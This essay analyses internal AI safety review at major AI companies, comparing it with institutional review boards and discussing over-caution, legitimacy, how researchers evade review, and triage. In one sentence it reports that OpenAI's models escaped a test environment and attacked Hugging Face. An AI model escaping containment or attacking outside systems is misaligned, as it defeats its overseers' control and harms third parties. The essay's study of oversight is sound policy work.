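# Avoiding over-caution and loss of legitimacy in internal AI safety review

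## What internal AI safety review is, and why research ethics boards are a useful comparison

Internal AI safety review is how an AI company decides whether one of its own models, products or experiments may go ahead. The review might cover a new model ready for release, a training run, a feature that lets a model browse the web, or an experiment in which researchers give a model tools it could misuse. A person or group outside the team that built it looks at the evidence of danger. They, or an executive they advise, then approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions.

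A reviewer can either miss a hazard, by approving work that causes or could have caused serious harm, or make a false block, by stopping or restricting work that would have been safe. Rubber-stamping, which lets hazards through, means approving work without scrutiny that could have changed the decision. Over-caution means blocking, delaying or burdening work when the harm this is expected to prevent is smaller than the loss it causes.

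By that last definition, a restriction is over-cautious when its cost is greater than p × H, where p is how much it lowers the probability of some harm and H is what the harm would cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could do great damage, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. If the loss would be $200 billion, a restriction that cuts its probability by one in 10,000 is worth $20 million, so a delay that costs $5 million is justified and one that costs $50 million is over-cautious. But nobody can measure so small a probability for a new model. An estimate ten times higher would justify the $50 million delay too, so honest people can disagree about whether the same restriction is over-cautious.

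This also means that a false block isn't necessarily a mistake in judgement. Suppose one in every 100 models of a certain kind would cause a disaster, and no test can identify which one. If reviewers block them all, 99 of every 100 blocks will be false. Blocking them all may still be right, though this will do little to reassure engineers on the safe projects.

Engineers' view of the review matters because reviewers depend on them. Engineers run many of the tests, know where the weak spots are, and often decide what to submit. Legitimacy is the belief among people under review that the reviewer has a right to decide and that they should comply even when they disagree. An engineer who has lost that belief can describe a new model as a minor update or go straight to a friendly executive. The reviewer then sees less, so over-caution that erodes legitimacy leads to missed hazards. Rubber-stamping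 also erodes legitimacy, because people who have never seen a review change anything will treat it as paperwork.

### Who reviews and who decides at the main companies

At OpenAI, an internal group advises on whether to release a model, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Before a release, staff run automated tests on every covered model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, a Safeguards Report describes how the company would limit the risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or recommend further safeguards, but it cannot refuse a release. The chief executive or designee accepts any remaining risk and may act without the group's participation.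 OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group can decide some matters itself. When staff cannot tell whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, and it also approves the threat models that describe how harm might occur. It therefore has more say over which models are reviewed than over which are released. To guard against over-caution, the group should, under the framework, aim for the least disruptive recommendations that still deal with the risk. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

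OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* looks stricter. Written to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards bring it down. It also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. However, it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of who governs deployment, and under that framework the chief executive accepts the risk. The prohibition therefore depends on what the chief executive considers acceptable.

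OpenAI has begun to build a different process for training runs. Its early guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at tasks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the steps. One person or team writes the argument that the run is safe. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The file then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to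 change them.

Giving each reviewer a veto means more safe runs are blocked and fewer dangerous ones are approved. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly object to one safe run in 20 and would overlook the flaw in three dangerous runs out of ten. If they judge independently, at least one of them objects to about 14% of the safe runs, and all three miss the flaw in just under 3% of the dangerous ones. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Three people who read the same file, two of whom lead research, will tend to miss the same things, and the more their judgements agree, the closer the error rates come to a single reviewer's 5% and 30%. The dissent report is valuable mainly because it gives the reviewers something to read besides that file.

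Other companies divide authority differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features such policies share, and stresses that each policy is distinct. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, received the evidence on a model and made the decision. That wording implies that both had to approve a release, which would make the reviewer one of the deciders. Anthropic also promised to share the decision with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. In August 2026, Anthropic said its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*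 (2026).

Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Under the February 2025 version, a corporate governance body could block the general release of a model that had reached such a level, because release required that body to find the safety argument adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) later described a fuller process that includes explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 the company added a category, tracked capability levels, in certain domains.

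Microsoft's February 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's arrangement for releases. Staff send a recommendation to executive officers, who decide or delegate the decision. Staff have to argue in the recommendation that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so whoever decides sees from the start what would be lost by refusing.

None of these arrangements gives an outsider a binding vote. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. These organizations supply evidence, but OpenAI still makes the decisions.

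### The reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team

Advisers and deciders both rely on the people who gather the evidence. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did much of that work, assessing catastrophic risks from the company's models and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which drew on that report, senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

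OpenAI disputed the account on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two sides seem to agree on most of the arrangement but disagree about whether what remains is a team.

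Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. It followed a similar step in July, when OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president role and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). There is a decent argument for this. A central team's warnings can be filed and not acted on, and its members may write about models they seldom use. Specialists who work beside the engineers hear of problems sooner and know what a fix would require. If over-caution comes partly from reviewers' distance from the work, moving them closer should reduce it.

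Critics say OpenAI has lost an internal check. The Next Web counted this as the third safety structure that OpenAI had dismantled, and noted that it came weeks after the company's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models, and ahead of an expected stock-market listing. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team and left in 2024 for Anthropic, a competitor, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety for the sake of shiny products. Critics also object to the new structure itself, saying that no single team now has an overall view and that the people who judge the risk work inside the teams that ship the product.

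Part of this criticism overstates the old team's role. The Next Web wrote that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold, but on paper the Safety Advisory Group judged that and the chief executive decided how to respond. If the Financial Times is right, the company dispersed the people who produced the evidence and were visibly responsible for it. That is still a loss for legitimacy, because engineers and outsiders find it easier to trust a judgement when they know whose it is.

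OpenAI also continued to restrain itself. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, and the company admitted to "great cost and delays" in its research.

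The pause, though, did not closely follow the written rule. For a model at the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI let work continue where it met the new controls and said it would revise the framework. Neither announcement explained whether those controls met the Critical standard. This may well have been sensible, but an engineer with a run on hold could not have worked out from the published rules what would allow it to resume.

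### What an institutional review board is

AI companies have done this kind of review for only a few years, and outsiders have had little chance to study it. Ethics review of research on human subjects has a much longer record. In the US, a committee called an institutional review board, or IRB, must approve such research before it starts. Many other countries have equivalent bodies called research ethics committees. Some American hospitals and universities had such committees by the 1960s. Congress wrote them into law in the National Research Act of 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for forty years while withholding treatment, even after penicillin had become standard.

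The main federal regulations today, which people in the field call the Common Rule, apply to research that most federal agencies conduct or fund, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and devices. A board needs at least five members. They must include a scientist, a non-scientist, and a person with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in reviewing it. (Applied literally at an AI company, that last rule might disqualify everyone who owns its shares.)

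The regulations provide three levels of review:

- **Exempt.** Certain low-risk work, such as many anonymous surveys and studies of ordinary teaching methods, escapes most of the requirements. Institutions usually have someone confirm that the exemption applies.
- **Expedited.** The chair or one or more experienced members review work on a federal list that carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or of a routine medical examination. Minor changes to approved projects can go the same way.
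- **Full board.** Everything else goes to a meeting with a majority of the members present.

Members who handle an expedited review can approve a project or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. A single cautious member therefore cannot stop a low-risk study alone, whereas under OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, one objector is enough to stop a run.

A board may demand changes to a study's design and to how researchers recruit participants, inform them and protect their data. It can suspend or end research that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. When it rejects a project, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. University officials may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, can overrule a rejection by the company's internal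 safety reviewers.

### How far the comparison holds

The two kinds of review are structured similarly. Both take place before the proposed action and rely largely on evidence the applicant prepared. In both, the reviewers are mostly colleagues of the people they judge. The institution that pays for the review also wants the work to go ahead, since a hospital wants the grant and an AI company wants the release. (Some IRBs are commercial firms that charge a fee, which changes the source of the conflict of interest but does not remove it.) Reviewers in both settings are also blamed more for approving a harmful project than for blocking a beneficial one, because the harm happens to identifiable people at a known time, while the lost benefits are mostly invisible.

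The people at risk are different in AI safety review, however. A participant in a drug trial can read a consent form and decline, but someone whose hospital loses its computers to an attack that a model made easier never had that choice. Consent, which takes up much of an IRB's attention, therefore has almost no counterpart in AI review. The Common Rule also tells IRBs not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as its effects on public policy. AI safety review cannot simply adopt an IRB's test of acceptable risk, because much of its work is judging what people might later do with the result.

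Speed is another difference. A study protocol mostly stays fixed, and the researcher needs approval before changing it. A model can change from week to week through further training, new tools and new kinds of user. OpenAI cited frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with deeper human investigation at intervals. In August 2026, it described a faster system for monitoring training and testing. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff in safety, security and research, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee that meets once a month can, at most, set the rule for such decisions in advance.

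Law plays a much smaller role in AI safety review than in research ethics review. An IRB's authority rests on federal regulation, and the government can stop an institution's research altogether, as it did at several universities around 2000. The California and European rules behind the *Frontier Governance Framework* put real duties on a company, but they let it set most of its own thresholds and choose who makes the decisions. A company can also rewrite its own rules under pressure, as Google's change of course in 2022 and 2023 suggests. The *Preparedness Framework* provides for such pressure by letting OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that this adds no meaningful risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the competitor.

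Finally, some harms from AI cannot be remedied. People have died in clinical trials, but enrollment limits how many people a trial can harm, and a board can stop it. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm it could cause is immediate or irremediable. In the terms used earlier, H becomes very large, so a reviewer of the most capable models should accept more false blocks than an IRB would. Such a reviewer also gets less practice, because a company trains only a few frontier models, while a big university's boards handle thousands of projects a year and can learn from their errors.

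The IRB lessons that should carry over are about how people under review respond to long waits, contradictory rulings and unexplained demands, and about how sorting by risk affects a reviewer's workload. Nothing suggests that software engineers tolerate such treatment better than biologists do. They may tolerate it less, because an engineer at an AI company can often appeal to an executive who can overrule the reviewer, or leave for a competitor, while an academic under a binding board has fewer ways to avoid its decisions.

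The recommendation IRB critics press hardest, that boards should review less, may not carry over to AI safety review. Much of their evidence comes from surveys, interviews and studies of existing records, where the worst likely outcome is a breach of confidentiality. That evidence is a good reason not to review a change to the layout of a chatbot's answers, but it has little bearing on a model that might break into well-defended systems without human help.

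## Why researchers come to resent review, and what they do then

Most researchers who complain about ethics boards agree that somebody should check their work. In *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, Labude, Shen and colleagues (2020) asked 98 people in Singapore who had put a project through review in the previous year about the effects of review. About 86% thought it helped to protect participants, and 74% thought it helped to keep the public's trust. Only half thought it made studies more valid, and 45% saw no effect on the science.

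Researchers object to how boards conduct reviews. They complain of long waits, fuss over trivia, demands that seem arbitrary, and reviewers who treat them as suspects. *More Than Cheating* (Spellecy and May, 2012), written by two ethicists who have served on boards, reports that small changes to the wording of consent forms are by far the most common revision boards ask for. One such change takes little work, but in a trial run at many hospitals, a new sentence at one of them can mean amending paperwork that other boards have already approved.

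### What researchers want from a board

Many of the figures on these complaints come from one questionnaire, the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool, which the psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher developed. It has 45 statements about a board, for example that it treats investigators with respect. Respondents rate each statement twice from one to seven, once for how important it is to doing their best work and once for how well it describes the board they know. A wide gap between the two ratings shows where the board disappoints them.

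Keith-Spiegel, Koocher and their colleagues first gave the survey to 886 American scientists. According to the comparison in Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Performance of IRBs in China*, the scientists rated prompt review most important, at 6.43. Members who keep personal bias out of their judgements came second (6.17), followed by a board that upholds participants' rights while helping research along (6.10) and a board that doesn't suppress research to avoid criticism (6.08). Having more than one member of the public on the board came last, at 2.68.

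Keith-Spiegel drew attention to another result in an interview with a trade newsletter, *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006). Asked what they need from a board to do their best work, scientists put qualities to do with fair treatment at the top of the list and protecting research participants seventh. That doesn't mean they oppose protecting participants, and a statement that combined participants' rights with helping research came third. Still, the ranking suggests that researchers judge a board mainly by how it treats them, since they rarely see the harm it prevents.

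The 71 people in Singapore who completed the questionnaire were more exact about where their boards fell short. These are some of their average ratings:

| Statement about the board | Importance | Own board |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews protocols in good time | 6.63 | 3.80 |
| Acts as an ally, not a hurdle | 6.40 | 3.76 |
| Has enough resources | 6.44 | 3.88 |
| Admits its errors and delays, and corrects them | 6.50 | 4.11 |
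| Applies suitably flexible consent rules | 6.24 | 3.92 |
| Treats investigators with respect | 6.41 | 5.31 |
| Puts protecting participants first | 6.39 | 5.79 |

Respondents rated their boards fairly well on respect and concern for participants but poorly on speed and usefulness. People with experience of studies that use only existing data, where nobody takes a drug or has an operation, rated their boards lower than other respondents did on 12 of the 45 statements. They may have borne the full burden of review for a small part of its benefit. The sample is small, though, and because Labude and colleagues don't know how many people received the invitation, they can't tell whether dissatisfied people were more likely to reply.

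Some researchers are much more content with review. Liu and colleagues surveyed 757 people in China, about half of them researchers, and the researchers gave their own ethics boards a median rating of six out of seven, the same as board employees did. If researchers across China feel that way, resentment isn't an inevitable result of review, but the survey probably underrepresents researchers who avoid ethics boards. Liu and colleagues recruited through groups on WeChat, a messaging app, that had grown out of training events for researchers and ethics staff. About 84% of respondents had taken ethics training in the past three years, and they rated their boards higher than the other respondents did.

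An Australian survey provides better evidence that review can help researchers. It covered people who study suicide, a subject likely to make any committee nervous. *Dealing with Ethical Concerns in Suicide Research* reports that 94% of respondents said they were able to go ahead once they had dealt with the committee's concerns. About half thought this had improved the study, often by making the design clearer or the study safer. One in five thought it had done damage.

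### Why boards misread the complaints

Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, wanted to know how the people who serve on ethics review boards saw all this. For *The Ethics Police?* (Klitzman 2011), he took a list of the 240 US institutions with the most research funding from the National Institutes of Health and approached every fourth one. He interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 of these institutions by telephone, for two hours each.

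All of them knew that researchers were unhappy, but many did not accept that they had power over anyone. They saw themselves as "merely following the regulations" and subject to audit by federal agencies. An administrator argued that a board has no power because it can't take revenge on a rude doctor by postponing his study to a later meeting. A chair conceded that her board could forbid a study but pointed out that it had never done so.

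These answers miss what researchers are complaining about. Few accuse the board of a vendetta, and a board that never rejects a study can still delay it for months or make its author rewrite it. Klitzman also points out that boards interpret the same regulations differently, so each must be exercising some discretion. Reviewers who believe they are only relaying rules have no reason to ask whether their own demands were worth making.

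AI safety reviewers have even less excuse for saying "the framework requires it", because their company wrote the framework, often with their help.

Boards have a fair complaint in return, that they are blamed for other people's delays. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a researcher who said a slow board had lost him a study, but the protocol was dated July and had not reached the board until February. At another institution, the chair thought the real bottlenecks were the scientific advisory committee and the contracts office. Managers sent studies to a commercial board instead, and the chair doubted that any started sooner. Confidentiality prevents a board from answering such charges in public.

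Klitzman did not interview researchers, so these stories come from only one side, but they fit what is known about how many people handle an application. *Research approvals iceberg* describes a low-risk study in England that needed approval from 89 professionals. Someone who has waited on that many people will tend to blame the body whose name they know. The study's researchers had never met a colleague who could mention an upcoming application without grimacing, although some of those colleagues said afterwards that the process had gone smoothly and had even been useful. A review team that has become faster should therefore expect its reputation to take longer to improve.

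### What makes a procedure feel fair

Organisational justice theory, from the psychology of work, offers an explanation for why treatment matters so much. People judge the fairness of what they get from an organisation (distributive justice), but they also judge how fairly it made the decision, whether or not they welcome the outcome (procedural justice), and how its staff behaved towards them and explained themselves. The theory predicts that people who think the process was unfair will accept bad news less readily and break rules more readily.

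The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that a procedure has to meet before people will call it fair, which *Breaking the silence*, a paper on mistreatment at work, summarises. Applied to review, they come to this:

- Consistency. The same standard applies to everyone at every meeting. Spellecy and May complain that a board may read a regulation differently depending on who turns up.
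- Freedom from bias. Reviewers don't decide out of self-interest, dislike of a person or distaste for a method.
- Accuracy. The decision rests on correct information. The head of a research firm in the Philippines waited a long time for a board's comments and found that they were about somebody else's study, according to *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*.
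- Correctability. Someone can get a wrong decision changed, for instance on appeal.
- Representation. The people whom a decision affects have a say in it.
- Ethicality. The process itself is decent. One board member told Klitzman that investigators arrived nervous because the board was known for "grilling" them, and thought this no bad thing.

In *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), Koocher recalls a board that began to break the accuracy rule and then corrected itself. He wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents, with their permission, whether they ever worried about dying. Researchers elsewhere had asked hundreds of young people the same question and reported no ill effects. A physician on the board objected that you can't ask children such things, and other members began to waver. Koocher's team pointed to the earlier research, and the board let the study go ahead. If the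 board had refused to hear them, one member's gut feeling would have stopped the study.

As that case suggests, several of Leventhal's rules also improve decisions. A reviewer who checks the facts and is open to correction should wrongly block less work and miss fewer hazards.

Representation is harder to apply. Keith-Spiegel says that researchers feel better for being heard even when the board turns them down again, which is probably true. But researchers can feel heard without having any influence, and a courteous process can make a poor decision easier to accept. In AI safety review, the engineers are also present while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not, so a procedure that seems fair to everyone in the room may leave those people out.

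### Does unfair treatment lead to misconduct?

Brian Martinson, a researcher at HealthPartners Institute in Minnesota, has spent years with colleagues on this question. In 2002 they surveyed scientists with funding from the National Institutes of Health, drawing a sample of 4,160 people early in their careers and 3,600 in mid-career, as they describe in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research*. More than 3,000 replied, roughly two in five. Half of them admitted to having failed to follow the rules of a research grant in the past three years, though few admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, according to Agres, in *Ain't Misbehavin'?*

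*Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* found that scientists were more likely to report their own misbehaviour if they thought they had been treated unfairly, whether in outcomes or in procedures. In 2006 and 2007, the same team ran a postal survey of 5,000 randomly chosen faculty members at 50 leading US universities. *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* used this survey and again found that fairness at work and good conduct went together.

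Pooled results from ordinary workplaces suggest how strong the link is likely to be. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites a correlation of −0.22 between procedural justice, meaning how fair people think the procedures are, and harmful behaviour at work. If half of all staff misbehaved at some point, a correlation of that size would mean that about 61% of the half who see less fairness would misbehave, against 39% of the other half. A manager should care about that difference, but plenty of people with no complaint would still misbehave.

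The corresponding figure for unfair outcomes was −0.28, about the same or slightly stronger. So if a review team blocks too much, engineers will probably resent it however politely it writes to them.

These correlations don't show that unfairness causes misconduct. Scientists who cut corners have a motive to call the rules unfair, and have probably had more trouble with the people who enforce them. Some people may be inclined both to feel wronged and to break rules. The data are also self-reported, and the worst offenders may have chosen not to respond.

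The results are also hard to apply to review because Martinson's team asked about fairness in scientists' working lives generally, which includes their departments and universities as well as regulators. *Getting from Regulatory Compliance to Genuine Integrity* (Martinson, 2013) explains that scores on a later questionnaire, which does cover how respectful review boards are, correlate with self-reported behaviour in the expected direction. But only three of the questionnaire's 32 questions deal with the quality of the boards' oversight. Others cover supervisors, training and pressure to publish, any of which could account for much of the correlation.

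Keith-Spiegel came closer to isolating the effect of review. She had researchers read a story about an investigator whose proposal a board had rejected, and she varied how fairly the board treated him. In every version he went on to commit some form of misconduct. The researchers always disapproved, but they had far more sympathy for him when the board had treated him badly. This suggests that colleagues would be slower to condemn him, and perhaps slower to report him, though it doesn't show that they would have done the same as he did. Slower reporting matters in a company that relies on its engineers to speak up.

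### How researchers get around a board

The least visible response is to avoid the research altogether. A member of one board told Klitzman that some faculty had learned to stay away from vulnerable groups to avoid review, so nobody could, for example, observe bullying in a schoolyard. A social scientist in the Philippines had given up experiments at the mere thought of rejection. Researchers who do this break no rules and leave no record of the lost work, so a board can go on believing that it has never stopped a study.

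Internal review could make AI less safe if it steers researchers away from useful experiments. Some of the most valuable give a model a chance to deceive its operators or misuse a tool, and they look alarming on a review form. If a team expects three weeks of questions about such a test and none about a routine one, it has a reason to run the routine one.

Other researchers apply but are not fully honest in their applications. *The IRB paradox* (Keith-Spiegel and Koocher, 2005) gives examples. One investigator, tired of what he saw as picky objections, wrote long protocols that he knew would bore the reviewers, and left out or distorted whatever they might dislike. Another gathered most of her data through ordinary classroom assignments and homework. When she found something interesting, she asked the board for permission to use the data, describing it as already collected for teaching. An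 engineer could similarly run an experiment under the label of debugging and later ask to publish the results.

One researcher in the collection, frustrated by long reviews, routinely began gathering data before the board had approved the study. Another never applied for approval when he thought the consent rules were too strict. In the worst case, a man lost two appeals, then submitted a paper that contained contrived data and described his procedures as meeting the board's demands.

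Researchers can also take a protocol to one review board after another until one approves it. The Food and Drug Administration decided not to ban this practice, known as "IRB shopping." Spellecy and May cite a trial whose sponsors withdrew it from one institution when rejection looked imminent. If they had waited for the rejection, they would have had to disclose it to the other boards. An AI company usually has a single review body, so its engineers have less opportunity to seek out another and more reason to appeal to the reviewers' superiors.

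It is unclear how common any of this is. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's cases come from anonymous respondents and colleagues' stories, mostly about social and behavioural research, and Keith-Spiegel thinks the extreme forms are rarer in medicine, where the risks and the chance of discovery are greater. She and Koocher also argue that boards will rarely detect the deceptions, so a clean record is poor evidence of honesty. Companies have an advantage in detecting them because large training runs and experiments use computers that the company owns and logs, so a reviewer can compare what ran with what people submitted. That would expose early starts and missing applications, but not experiments that nobody dared to propose.

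Spellecy and May think that widespread cheating should make people question the review system as well as the cheats. They argue that nobody can obey a rule that is contradictory or that they have no means of knowing, which is hard to dispute. They also draw on a more contested idea from legal philosophy, that rules lose their authority when the people subject to them stop accepting them. Taken to its extreme, this would let any group of engineers abolish safety review by ignoring it, but a more modest version seems right. A manager who finds that a team has disguised a project should ask why the honest route looked so much worse, as well as who filled in the form.

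### The same complaints at Meta and Google DeepMind

AI companies have published nothing like the IRB surveys, so the evidence on their staff comes mostly from journalists and unnamed employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* cites a Meta employee who said that staff were circulating memos in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Before a launch or publication, staff had to answer questions about the risks of publicity, including how people might misinterpret the work, and public relations staff reviewed some projects. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always considered the efficiency of review but that making the right decisions came first.

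Meta's recent record supported both sides of the dispute over review. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said that its chatbot Blenderbot had bored the public "because it was made safe". But Blenderbot had also made racist comments, and in November 2022 Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific text, three days after launch, amid criticism that its summaries were inaccurate and sometimes biased. The memo writers could call the review process slow, but it would be hard to argue that it had stopped everything doubtful.

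Some of the frustration with safety review at Google came from a feeling that managers' fear of bad publicity kept the best technology from becoming products. But Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, said in the same article that people who warned of harm were lucky to get invited to a meeting. As with Klitzman's boards, the people who raised concerns felt powerless even though the people who wanted to build felt blocked. Both groups may have been right, if executives were holding products back for their own reasons.

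Researchers at Google DeepMind complained about restrictions on publishing papers. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI and made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in a product. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

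The scientists said that the purpose of review was to protect the company's competitive edge. This dispute differs from the one between researchers and IRBs, because scientists who joined to do open research may reject the aim as well as the procedure, and quicker or politer review won't win them over. At all three companies, staff had grounds to suspect that a "risk" could mean a risk to the company's image or its lead over rivals. American scientists said that one of the things they wanted most was a board that doesn't suppress research to avoid criticism. If the people who ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon also ask whether a paper will embarrass the product team, engineers may come to hear both questions the same way.

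It is much harder to tell whether the stricter rules drove people out of DeepMind. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff through public information, estimates that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But current and former staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. The Decoder, citing CNBC, adds that many researchers couldn't get enough time on Google's own chips, which the company was also selling to competitors such as Anthropic. Zeki's figures can't separate the effect of publication review from any of these other causes.

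## Deciding which work needs review, and how much

A company can prevent some of this resentment by exempting harmless work from review. It can do this through triage, which means sorting submissions by risk so that each gets no review, light review or full review. Suppose a review team has 60 hours a week and receives 40 submissions. If it divides its time equally, each submission gets an hour and a half, which is more than a new button needs but far too little for a model that can write malware. If it instead lets 28 through without review, spends an hour on each of nine others and keeps three hours for spot checks, it has 48 hours left for the three that could do real damage.

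Triage therefore guards against both over-caution and missed hazards, but only if projects are sorted correctly. Sorting a harmless project too high delays it and takes up some of the reviewers' time. Even good reviewers can't catch a dangerous project that was sorted too low, because they never see it.

### How ethics boards mis-sort

Hospitals differ widely in how they use the three levels of ethics review (exempt, expedited and full board). Elaine Larson, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, and her team studied working conditions in intensive care using only a survey of nurses and some existing records. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that of the 68 hospitals that took part, 14 treated the study as exempt and 12 sent it to the full board. Most of the others gave it expedited review, which Larson's team thought was the right level. Approval took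 between one and 303 days.

Seven medical schools also differed on how to review the same trial of online teaching modules. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* reports that one school required full review, four used expedited review and two exempted the trial.

Part of the trouble was that reviewers found the rules "vague and difficult" to apply, according to Walch-Patterson (2020), in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*. Larson, who sat on a board, thought that boards were also becoming overcautious because they worried about accidentally missing something. A reviewer who is unsure which level of review is right can always choose the higher one and never have to answer for it. That would help explain why boards underused the exempt category, although it suited the vast majority of social and behavioural studies, as *Reimagining Human Research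 Protections for 21st Century Science* pointed out in 2016.

A light review track can also be as slow as full review. In Larson's study, expedited review took a median of 30 days and full review took 25. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the five-day gap means little, but expedited review should have been faster. Marjorie Speers, who ran an organisation that accredits research-protection programmes, suggested two causes to Relias Media. A hospital may have only a couple of people to do expedited reviews, and a reviewer may be less confident deciding alone than on a full board. An AI company that sets up a light track should give it enough reviewers and make clear that they won't be blamed for using it.

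### What happened when the US exempted more research

The US government tried to improve how studies are sorted for review when it revised the Common Rule. In 2015, officials proposed a class of "exclusions" that would need no review, and an official tool for deciding which studies were exempt. Commenters asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how anyone would document it. Researchers wouldn't support the tool because they had no chance to test it. The government dropped both ideas, and the revised rule, known as the 2018 requirements, took effect in January 2019.

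The revision still exempted much more research than before. As Walch-Patterson explains, researchers can now run a survey that records people's identities without ordinary review if a board's chair or a designee checks the privacy protections. The same goes for brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults, such as comparing students' test results with and without music. Many studies of medical records became exempt because health-privacy law already covers them. The revision also removed oral history and journalism from the definition of research. Two further exemptions, for stored data and tissue samples, require institutions to track everyone who refuses consent, and Walch-Patterson doubted that these exemptions would ever be practical.

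The other big change was that boards no longer have to re-examine every approved study at least once a year. They can skip this for studies eligible for expedited review, and for those that have finished their interventions and are only analysing data or following patients through ordinary care. A board can still insist on re-review, according to the *2018 Requirements FAQs* from the federal Office for Human Research Protections. The government also promised to reconsider the list of work eligible for expedited review at least every eight years. An AI company would need to revisit its own list several times a year.

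Min-Fu Tsan, a research scientist in Richmond, Virginia, measured the effects at 107 to 109 hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, compared audits from before and after the change:

| Measure | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt studies, as a share of all active studies | 6.1% | 6.2% | 21.9% |
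| Audited studies that needed re-review | 83.2% | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Serious, unexpected harms from research, per 100 audited studies | 0.39 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
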